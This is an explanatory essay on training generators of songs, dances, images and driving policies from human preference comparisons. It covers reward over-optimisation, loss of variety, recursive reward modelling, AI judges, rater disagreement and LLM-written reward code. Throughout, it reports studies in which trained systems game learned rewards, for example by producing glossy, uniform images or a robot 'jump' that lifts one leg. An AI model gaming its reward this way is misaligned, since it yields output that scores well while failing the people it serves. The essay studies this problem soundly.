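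The proof assumes that each output's quality is independent of the others', so comparing some outputs gives no information about the rest. This is too pessimistic for a real reward model, which can recognise similar songs. The experiments don't depend on that assumption. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested the small models on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 answers.

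For the smallest reward model, the formula, which uses the square root of a logarithm, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached. A plain logarithm explained 99.0% and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are much clearer. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, and they list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

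### Whether larger reward models resist

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested larger reward models on ByteDance's image and video generators. Their reward model takes a prompt, a new image and a reference image, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. They built versions with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and used each to train the same generators.

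People then checked whether the images matched their prompts. The image generator Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 out of 100 before this training, 74.9 after training with the smallest reward model and 84.8 with the largest. For videos made from text, the share of judgements favouring the trained generator exceeded the share against it by 28 percentage points with the smallest reward model and 49 with the largest.

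The reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar data helps explain the improvement. On comparisons from other collections, their accuracy rose from 69% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. Wu and colleagues found that this accuracy predicted the generator's final quality better than accuracy on comparisons similar to the training data did.

They also claim to have stopped generators from exploiting the reward, but the evidence is weaker. It rests on how much the rewards varied late in training. With small reward models the variation almost vanished, which the team interprets as a sign that the generator had settled on one type of high-scoring image. With the largest, the rewards still varied widely. But this variation doesn't show that people would agree with the scores, and a larger model may simply give more varied scores to similar images. A direct test would be to have people rate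 images from successive stages of training and check whether the ratings ever fell.

### How preference training narrows variety

A generator's work can also stay attractive while becoming less varied. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, using 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, art styles, layouts, and kinds of light and colour. They used several methods to train FLUX, a widely used image generator, with rewards from HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences between images.

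| Training method | Learned reward | Style coverage | Variety of light and colour | Variety of layout | Similarity of faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX) | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.280 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.348 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.391 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.259 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.251 |

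Style coverage compares the range of generated styles with the range in real paintings, and a value of 1 would mean the two are equal. Higher numbers mean more variety in the columns for style, light and colour, and layout, but less variety in the column for face similarity.

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost about three quarters of its style coverage. Both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. Their images also scored lower than the untrained generator's on an independent predictor of visual appeal. The reward model gave higher scores to smooth, glossy images, and both methods trained the generator to produce them regardless of the prompt.

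Chen and colleagues' repair, D²-Align, corrects the reward instead of limiting how far the generator may move. HPS-v2.1 turns the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers and scores how closely they match. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a shift $b$ in the prompt's numbers $e$:

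$$e_{+} = \mathrm{norm}(e+b), \quad e_{-} = \mathrm{norm}(e-b), \quad \tilde e = e_{-} + 1.5\,(e_{+} - e_{-}).$$

Here "norm" rescales a list to a standard length. A program finds the shift that gives the highest scores to images from the untrained generator. It then fixes that shift and trains the generator on the corrected score, which uses $\tilde e$ in place of $e$. Since the untrained generator's images vary a lot, the correction presumably reduces the glossy style's advantage.

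Twenty evaluators chose D²-Align's image as the best of five 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In a separate test of variety in light and colour, they chose D²-Align 33.7% of the time, the untrained generator 26.7% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained theirs for 300. Steps aren't directly comparable between methods, but SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety, so short training may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues report that adding their correction to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, also reduced the loss of variety.

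### From images to art and driving

These results are for images and videos, and they apply only in part to songs and dances. The narrowing will probably carry over to songs, because song developers use similar generators and training methods. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to one polished sound could make a waltz and a punk song come out alike. Music may be more vulnerable than images and videos, since Google's reward model for music was only somewhat better than chance and the generator soon began to exploit it.

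The gains from larger reward models are less certain to carry over, because a larger model may be better at judging whether an output matches its prompt without being better at judging its aesthetic quality. Wu and colleagues measured whether an image showed the requested objects and actions, which is much easier to judge than whether a song is moving. They left aesthetics and the quality of motion to future work.

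In driving, exploiting the reward is a bigger problem than losing variety. Each action of a car affects what happens next, whereas an image generator starts over with every prompt. A policy that learns to follow other cars more closely will face sudden braking at distances that no rater judged.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues asked for many at first, then halved the rate each time the total amount of training doubled. This gave the reward model a good start and still covered new behaviour. Contractors answered at uneven rates, and the researchers suspect that this made the answers less useful by concentrating them on a narrow range of behaviour.

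Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that dividing training into $k$ rounds, and fitting a new reward model to fresh comparisons in each, raises the final score by $b\,d\log k$. In the invented example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a single round had lost its whole gain by $d = 7.4$. Four rounds covering the same total distance would gain about 5.1. This assumes that every round works as well as the first and that the distances add up, which the researchers didn't test. Four rounds of 5,000 whole-song comparisons would take 2,000 hours of listening.

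New comparisons don't always help, either. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech system that improved through three rounds of DPO and got worse in the fourth. A program generated the comparisons, so we can infer little about what would have happened with fresh human answers.

Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models like those in the 2017 and drone experiments, can show that a prediction is unreliable. If five models all give a song a high score, the policy gets the full reward. If their scores differ, the developer can use the lowest one or subtract a penalty. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though in the words of one study's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can't detect mistakes that all its members share,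 including those that come from the raters' blind spots.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the base model, but it penalises good and bad changes alike. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with the penalty gave no better true score at a given distance from the base model than training without it. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) left the penalty out of their image and video training because it made little difference. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety, since a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

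Combining several rewards makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one of them. Xue and colleagues found that FLUX produced unnatural, "oily" images when they trained it on HPS-v2.1 alone. They added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches its description. Because the two use different scales, the training program compares each image with others made from the same prompt:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_i^k - \mu^k}{\sigma^k}.$$

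Here $r_i^k$ is the score reward $k$ gives to image $i$, and $\mu^k$ and $\sigma^k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward's scores within the group. An image one standard deviation above the mean on both rewards gets 2, while an image two above on the first reward and two below on the second gets 0.

On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, numbers and colours, FLUX fell from 0.659 to 0.561 with HPS-v2.1 alone and rose to 0.687 with both rewards. But when Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with DanceGRPO and the same two rewards, it scored 0.581, well below its 0.663 before training. Its style coverage also fell to 0.108, a larger drop than with HPS-v2.1 alone. Adding a second reward protects the qualities that reward measures, but neither of these rewards measured variety.

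Early stopping means ending training before quality falls. It takes little effort and works with any method, but the developer has to know when quality has peaked.

### When only people can detect the decline

The learned reward rises both before and after quality peaks, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell when quality begins to fall. Detecting the decline requires a measure that played no part in training. The Atari experiments had the hidden game score, and the experiments with the general movement generator had a program that recognised wrong actions.

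A driving simulator could show that a policy trained on passengers' preferences was causing more collisions, but not that it was becoming ruder. For songs, most automatic measures of musical appeal come from networks trained on people's ratings, so these measures may share the reward model's faults and rise along with its scores.

Broukhim and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of preference learning in audio and found few explicit reports of systems exploiting their rewards. Both cases they describe involve speech and were easy to hear. One system asked users to repeat clear recordings, so its developers added such replies to the next round of training as rejected examples. The other spoke slowly and pronounced every word too carefully. A gradual loss of originality in songs would be much harder to notice, so the shortage of reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

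A developer can ask listeners instead, but small declines take many answers to detect. Suppose listeners prefer a trained generator's songs to the base model's 60% of the time at one stage of training and 55% later. For that drop to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 780 comparisons at each stage. If each comparison involves two three-minute songs, each check would take 78 hours of listening. Seven checks would take 546 hours, more than the 500 hours needed to collect 5,000 whole-song comparisons for training.

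## Whether people can judge such work, and whether they agree

If two raters watch the same pair of drives and choose differently, one of them may have missed a cyclist at the edge of the picture. In that case one drive was safer, and a better view would have shown it. But when two attentive listeners prefer different songs, there may be no fact about which song is better. Replays and assistants help raters notice what they missed, but when tastes differ, someone has to decide whose preferences the system should serve.

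Raters' answers alone don't show whether they disagree because of mistakes or differences in taste. One test is to give raters more time and help. If their answers converge, some of the disagreement probably came from mistakes, although training can also teach people to share a taste.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The case for learning from comparisons assumes that people can judge work more easily than they can produce it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had the same trained staff write summaries of book passages and compare a model's summaries. Comparing was three times as fast as writing. For the first 5,000 to 10,000 examples, a comparison improved the model about as much as a written summary. After 10,000 to 20,000 examples, further comparisons were far more useful than further summaries.

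The difference in speed between judging and making is larger for songs and dances. Comparing two three-minute songs takes six minutes, while writing one usually takes hours. The professional choreographers in the CustomDance test spent about an hour on each 90-second piece. A viewer could compare two of these pieces in three minutes. Driving is an exception, because most adults can drive for an hour, but comparing two hour-long drives takes two hours.

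People can judge quickly and still be wrong. For example, someone can choose the more exciting of two ballets without noticing that one of its lifts could injure a dancer.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues call their proposal for helping raters recursive reward modelling. It works as follows:

1. People compare attempts at a narrow task that they can judge unaided, and a first system learns the task from their answers.
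2. That system helps people judge attempts at a harder task, for example by summarising them or by checking one aspect.
3. A reward model learns from these better-informed answers, and reinforcement learning trains a second system to do the harder task.
4. The second system helps people judge a harder task still, and the process repeats.

Each assistant's task must be simpler than the task it helps people judge. As the chain of assistants gets longer, people have to trust the assistants with a larger share of the checking.

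For a song, the first system might learn to find every place where a melody returns. People can check each match by playing the two passages one after the other. A second system could use those matches to describe the form of the whole song. A rater would then hear two songs and answer questions such as whether the last chorus adds anything to the first, whether the middle section leads back naturally, and whether the stressed words fall on stressed notes. After answering, the rater would say which song is better, and that judgment would be used to train the songwriting system.

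A ballet needs more levels of assistance. One assistant could check a single dancer's balance and control in phrases of a few seconds. Another could use its reports to find collisions, poor unison and risky lifts in a group. A third could summarise each scene, including which dancer stands out and what has changed in the story. An expert might then compare two versions of an act from the summaries and a few selected passages, instead of spending 90 minutes watching both.

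In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested investigating whether one system could propose how to divide the judgement while another looked for important omissions, such as the lack of a question about how the dancing relates to the music. They also suggested investigating whether using several assistants together, or training assistants to look for mistakes, could keep small errors from growing from one level to the next.

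### OpenAI's book summaries

In the main early trial of this approach, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, a language model, to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into short sections, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined several summaries together for the model to summarise, and this was repeated until there was one summary of the whole book.

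Raters compared summaries at every level, but judged each one only against the text the model had been given, which might itself be a series of summaries. So they could judge a summary of a long section of a novel without reading the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better.

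The whole-book summaries scored much lower than summaries at any individual level. Mistakes accumulated from one level to the next, and many of the whole-book summaries read more like a list of events than a story. Adding training on the upper levels didn't help, since models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as those trained on all of it.

Some errors came from judging each part in isolation. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details spread across a book imply growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost even if every chapter summary is good.

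GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 word pieces at a time. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, which should prevent mistakes like the one about the dance, but raters still can't read a novel for every comparison.

### Adding up points

Many developers now divide the judgement with a written rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A language model acts as the judge and scores the work on every criterion. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a method for training a model on open-ended writing, the reward is the share of available points that a text earns:

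$$r = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is the maximum. Suppose a rubric for songs gives up to 5 points each for melody, lyrics and form. A song with a superb melody, superb lyrics and no form at all earns 5 + 5 + 0, or 10 out of 15. A decent song with scores of 4, 3 and 3 gets the same reward.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this problem with a method from exam marking. Instead of adding points, a program estimates the overall quality $\theta$ that best explains which criteria a piece of work meets. In the standard form of such a model, the chance of meeting criterion $i$ is

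$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

$b_i$ is how hard the criterion is to meet, and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates good work from bad. A criterion that good and bad songs meet equally often has an $a_i$ near zero and hardly affects the estimate. On four sets of tasks, most of them medical or scientific, this method raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard method. However, it requires all the criteria to reflect one underlying quality. That is plausible for a medical answer, but a song's melody and lyrics may be separate virtues, and a listener may care much more about one of them.

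*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which also deals with medicine and science, found that rubrics matched human preferences better when the model that wrote them had a reference answer to work from, but no such answer exists for a song.

### How well AI judges match people

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested an AI judge on 200 very short stories, half by Reddit users and half by five language models. The judge, Llama 3.3, scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, each in a separate session because early tests showed that its score for one quality affected its scores for the others. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the same stories without knowing who had written them.

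| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | Match between judge and people on human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its scores would be useless as a reward for making those stories more creative. People's scores for creativity rose with their scores for novelty and surprise, while the judge's rose most with elaboration, so a writing model trained on its scores would probably learn to add detail.

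The test probably makes the judge look somewhat worse than it is. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even a perfect judge would not have matched them closely. Llama 3.3 is also an older model, and Tutone and colleagues did not test stronger ones. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) had a much better result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores closely matched those of two human annotators. The annotators also agreed closely with each other on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration, but they may not represent other readers.

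Training a judge on human choices helps, at least on familiar material. The best reward model in *LitBench* (2025), trained on Reddit users' preferences, matched people's choices on 78% of story pairs. On new stories by two GPT models, people disagreed with its ranking 40% of the time. TuneJury, the program that predicts which song listeners prefer, was also less reliable on songs from new generators.

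An AI judge's rate of agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other, because a low rate can reflect disagreement among the people. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare research reports. The AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs of reports, so the difference could be due to chance.

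Karpathy suggested that a panel of language models might judge writing reasonably well, but a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific literature, two AI judges from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, even those where they matched experts poorly. The paper attributes this to a shared preference for polished text. If all the members of a panel share a bias, their agreement could make a developer confident in it.

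### What dividing a work can miss

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, studied which qualities can be put into words well enough for a rubric. One language model used a written description of a quality to mark which texts showed it. A second model received only the marked texts and had to work out the description. The researchers then applied the original and reconstructed descriptions to new texts and measured how closely the results matched. They did this for about 1,200 qualities and estimated how the match would improve with larger models.

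Qualities that depend on a short stretch of text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, passed easily from one model to the other. Those that depend on the whole text, such as the coherence of a fictional world, may do so with stronger models. A third group, including "comic voice", will probably not do so even then, and adding examples to the description helped little. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the qualities that the models handled poorly. For these, people's comparisons of two works could give a language model information that written criteria do not.

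Criteria can also depend on one another. A rough voice may suit a song about grief but spoil a lullaby, so a rubric that adds points for a smooth voice will score one of them wrongly. The designer can replace that criterion with "the voice suits the song", but the rater then has to listen to the song as a whole again to judge it.

Readers may also agree more about a whole work than about its parts. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports this pattern for the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of tests that experts apply to a story. The experts agree moderately on each test but strongly on the combined result. Averaging would produce some of this difference, since careless answers on separate tests tend to cancel out. Even so, a reward based on a few of the tests would be less reliable than one based on all of them.

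How much is lost when a judgment is split into parts depends on how the parts are combined. A rubric combines them with a formula, so anything outside its criteria has no effect on the reward. In recursive reward modelling, a person makes the final choice and can prefer a song for reasons that no assistant mentioned. People can hear a song in full, so there is little reason to take that choice away from them. Watching an hour-long ballet takes much more of a rater's time, but a rater who sees only summaries may miss the same things as a rubric.

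### How far raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.2 means that two raters agree 60% of the time, which is how often Google's researchers and the public agreed about music clips. The 90% agreement about natural movement would be a kappa of 0.8.

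*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had postgraduate training in creative writing with 516 college-educated readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts, one by a trained human writer and one by an AI system, and chose the better one. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others, which is barely better than chance.

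The groups also preferred different texts. When the AI systems worked from instructions and examples alone, trained readers chose the human excerpt with odds of about eight to one. General readers favoured the AI excerpts. A songwriting system trained on music teachers' preferences might therefore write quite different songs from one trained on the public's, even if every rater were careful.

Part of this gap may come from faults that only trained readers notice. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and general readers' preferences on writing quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after developers trained the AI on books by the author it was imitating. The paper suggests that the training removed clichés and awkward phrases, which experts had used to recognise AI text. General readers had either missed these faults or not minded them.

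Taste differs as well. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analysed 101 people's judgements of 1,471 stories and found two broad profiles. Some readers, mostly non-experts, cared most about readability and rich language, while others, mostly experts, cared about how the themes developed and how the emotional tone changed. Showing the first group a summary of the themes might not change their judgements, because they may already know about the themes and not care.

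Published agreement figures can hide these differences. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 11 professional evaluators' comparisons of creative writing. The evaluators first spent eight hours learning to apply a shared rubric. The collection keeps only pairs on which at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores differed clearly. This filtering gives a cleaner test of an AI judge but removes the works that divide people, which may include the most original ones.

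### Three listeners and three songs

Careful raters with steady tastes can still produce answers that no single reward fits. Suppose three listeners rank three songs:

| Listener | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ballad | Dance track | Folk song |
| Ben | Dance track | Folk song | Ballad |
| Chloe | Folk song | Ballad | Dance track |

Ana and Chloe prefer the ballad to the dance track, so it wins by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer the dance track to the folk song, and Ben and Chloe prefer the folk song to the ballad. To match all three majorities, the rewards would have to satisfy

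$$r(\text{ballad}) > r(\text{dance}) > r(\text{folk}) > r(\text{ballad}),$$

which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers gives all three songs the same reward and predicts an even split for each pair, although two thirds of the listeners agree each time. More answers from the same listeners wouldn't change this. Nobody has made a mistake, and each listener could have a perfectly good reward model of their own.

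### What training does with a 60/40 split

With only two songs, a reward model can match the votes exactly. If the votes split 60/40 in favour of song A, its reward is about 0.405 higher than song B's. Training a policy on that difference causes problems.

Suppose the base model writes the two kinds of song equally often. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by

$$e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

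With $\beta$ set to 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, so the system writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the split among listeners. With $\beta$ at 0.1, they become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the system writes A 98% of the time. The 40% of listeners who prefer B then almost never hear the kind of song they like. The designer may have lowered $\beta$ only to get better songs, but lowering it also makes the songs the minority prefers rarer.

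### How far averaged preferences can miss

A majority preference also doesn't show how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best average satisfaction a system could have given its users, divided by the average satisfaction it actually gives them. A distortion of 1 is ideal, and 2 means users get half the average satisfaction they could have had.

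To see how distortion arises, suppose 20% of listeners adore song A, which gives them a satisfaction of 1, and get nothing from song B. The other 80% mildly like B, which gives them 0.1, and get nothing from A. Average satisfaction is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B. Each listener chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number $\gamma$ multiplies the gap in satisfaction and so sets how consistently choices follow it. If $\gamma$ is 5, A's fans choose it 99.3% of the time and the other listeners choose it 37.8% of the time. Overall, A wins

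$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50$$

of the comparisons. The songs appear equally good, although A gives listeners 2.5 times as much satisfaction on average. The fans' preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their votes only about four times as far from an even split, because nobody can choose a song more than 100% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss completely. If each person answers one question and there are many options, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

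$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\gamma$ is 5. Collecting answers from more people doesn't lower it.

RLHF and DPO can do far worse, because their rewards depend on which pairs people happened to compare. Suppose raters almost always compared songs A and B with a famous hit rather than with each other. Nearly everyone prefers the hit to both, so the few votes for A or B come mostly from listeners with unusual tastes. If $\gamma$ is 10, one devoted fan of B among 1,000 listeners can give B the higher reward, even if the other 999 all slightly prefer A and A's average satisfaction is 100 times higher. This does no harm if the system can write the hit, but if its base model almost never writes anything like it, training steers it toward B instead of A.

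An alternative called Nash learning avoids this problem and achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy equally close to the base model. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, that would mean playing each song a third of the time.

These are worst cases, which Gölz and colleagues proved mathematically without measuring real listeners. The proofs also assume that different people's satisfaction can be compared on a common scale. But the conditions for these worst cases are plausible in art, where a small audience may love a work that most people find merely dull.

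### Whose taste to train on

One reply is to give each listener a personal reward model, as the discussion of conflicting preferences suggested. Nobody will spend 500 hours comparing songs to train one, so the model would have to start from other people's answers and adjust to a few of the listener's own. Gwern Branwen made 7,400 comparisons himself, and training on them didn't produce music he liked better. Taste also depends on the occasion. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* points out that people use music for dancing, for concentrated listening and as background, and that each use calls for different qualities. A personal model that ignored this might play dance music when the listener wanted something in the background.

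Several reward models, one for each broad taste, would need fewer answers from each person, but the developer must know which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues note that people cannot be sorted into groups if each of them answers anonymously and only once. Asking each listener for even a few dozen choices, and recording who made them, could be more useful than collecting the same number of choices from anonymous listeners who each answer once. The developer could then match the mix of rewards to the audience, so that an audience split 60/40 between two tastes would get both kinds of song. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites work by Halpern, Micha and colleagues on calibrated rewards of this kind.

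Expert panels agree more and notice more, which makes them useful for judging technique and safety. But a panel settles disagreements about taste by leaving out most of the audience. A ballet company might want that, since it already trusts a director's taste, but a music service for the general public probably wouldn't.

When people disagree about creative work, the simplest response is to generate several pieces and let each person choose, which avoids averaging their preferences. This works only if the pieces differ, and preference training tends to make them more alike. It also helps little with driving, because how one car drives affects everyone nearby.

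### Preferences that change

All these replies treat a person's choices as evidence of a settled preference. Stuart Russell told Quanta Magazine that he sees two major obstacles to this: people's behaviour is so far from rational that their true preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and those preferences change, both over a lifetime and from one moment to the next.

A passenger who is late for work may choose the faster of two drives and regret it after a near miss. A person scrolling through songs may pick whatever has the loudest opening. If all raters do this, a reward model will learn to score loud openings highly. Asking the same people again when they are calm, or after they have heard the whole song, would show how much their first answers depended on circumstances.

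Preferences that change over longer periods are a particular problem when people judge unfamiliar art. A listener can enjoy a conventional song at once because it follows patterns they already know, while an unusual one may take several hearings. Comparisons after a single hearing would then favour the conventional song, even if the listener would prefer the unusual one a month later. At the 1913 premiere of Stravinsky's ballet *The Rite of Spring*, part of the Paris audience jeered, yet orchestras now perform the music around the world. This example is chosen with hindsight, and many other works that audiences disliked at first have stayed unpopular.

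Tutone and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence on first impressions. People gave slightly lower ratings to stories whose wording was harder for a language model to predict, with correlations of about −0.2 for how effective and how detailed the stories seemed. This fits the argument about unfamiliar work, but unpredictable wording can also be a sign of clumsy writing. The readers weren't asked to reread the stories later, so the experiment doesn't show whether their ratings of the unusual ones would have risen.

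It also isn't obvious that the later preference should always count for more. Repetition can make people fond of a jingle they would rather forget, and a system trained on what people come to like could learn to change their taste instead of serving it. Russell proposes learning people's preferences about such changes, which he calls meta-preferences. A listener might be glad to have learned to like a difficult piece of music but resent having come to like a catchy one through repetition. To find out, a developer would have to ask the same people again after weeks of listening, whereas the raters in 2017 answered every few seconds.

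## The search for a better algorithm

The method would be easier to apply to large tasks if it needed fewer comparisons, made better use of raters, and learned rewards that stayed reliable during longer training. To try to achieve this, researchers have changed every part of the 2017 system, including which pairs the program shows, what answers raters may give, what form the reward takes, and how training turns the reward into a policy.

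Improvements that sound sensible don't always work. Christiano and colleagues found that sending raters the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most worsened performance on some tasks. Two of the 2026 methods described below use random selection instead.

### Reward functions written by a language model

A reward model usually starts with no information about the task. Training even a simulated robot just to press a button can take more than 10,000 comparisons, according to *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024). A language model has already learned roughly what pressing a button involves, and can write that knowledge into the code of a reward function.

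Ma, Liang and colleagues used this idea in Eureka (2023). GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one, and a task score identifies the best reward function, which GPT-4 then revises. Eureka therefore needs a measure of success, which a song or a dance lacks.

ICPL replaces the task score with a person's choices. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The language model then gets the reward functions for those two policies, a record of how the functions' parts behaved during training, and a summary of how the best function has changed between rounds. It uses these to write six new functions.

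In each of the five rounds, picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the rest takes four. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, so the total is $5 \times 9 + 4 = 49$.

In tests on nine simulated robot tasks, a program made the choices using the true score. With 49 comparisons, ICPL matched or beat three standard preference-learning methods that used 15,000. On a version of the four-legged Ant, ICPL scored 12.0 and the best of the other three methods scored 8.5.

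Without any feedback, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions from its own knowledge, and the best one did at least as well on all nine tasks as the three methods did with 15,000 comparisons. On Ant it scored 9.4, and feedback raised that to 12.0. However, the test favoured ICPL, because its score was the best of 150 trained policies, while each rival apparently had five.

When volunteers made the choices, the score on Ant was 11.1. On a humanoid robot it was 8.4, hardly better than the 8.3 without feedback.

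Yu and colleagues also tried to make a humanoid robot jump like a person, a task that has no score. The most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the only requirement is to leave the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. Later rounds built on this attempt until the robot bent both legs and jumped. Of 20 new viewers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. All 20 compared the same two policies, so the result may not hold for other training runs. The experiment does show how a person can see promise in a failed attempt that would score badly on a simple measure.

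Reward code suits driving and the physical side of dance because a simulator has variables for speed, distance and the position of each joint, but no variable measures whether a melody is memorable. Raters also wait several hours between rounds while the policies train, and for songs each round could require training six song generators.

### Combining written and learned rewards

Reward code may leave out things that a person would notice. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to hammer in a nail. If a designer picks the reward function that moves the nail furthest, the arm may learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

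CoRe adds two rewards together. A language model writes one as code, and a network learns the other from images to supply what the code leaves out. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, compares pairs of short videos in place of a human rater. CoRe uses these comparisons to choose among candidate reward functions. Leaving out ties, the score of a candidate $\hat r$ is

$$F(\hat r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(\sigma^+,\,\sigma^-)\in\mathcal D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat R(\sigma^+) > \hat R(\sigma^-)\big],$$

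where $\mathcal D$ is the set of comparisons, $\sigma^+$ is the preferred clip, $\sigma^-$ is the other one, and $\hat R$ adds up the candidate's reward over a clip. A function that ranks 400 of 500 pairs as Gemini did scores 0.8. This takes only arithmetic on recorded clips, so CoRe doesn't have to train a separate policy for every candidate, as Eureka and ICPL do.

The same comparisons train the image network with the Bradley-Terry loss. Gemini also estimates how much each frame matters, which helps the network learn which moments led to the preference. This could help with longer works, where one preference covers a lot of material.

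On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained with CoRe succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, nearly as many as the 99.3% for policies trained with a detailed hand-written reward. Policies trained with Eureka succeeded in 75.5%. Using only CoRe's reward code lowered its success rate to 83%, and using only its learned reward lowered it to 59%. On a real arm, the CoRe policy succeeded at hammering in 16 of 20 attempts, while the Eureka policy never succeeded.

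CoRe used only 500 comparisons for each of the seven tasks. Across all the simulated tasks, a training run cost an average of $0.37 in fees for the language and vision models. The experiment shows that the reward taught measurable skills, but no person supplied the preferences or judged the results, so it doesn't show that people would like how the robot moved.

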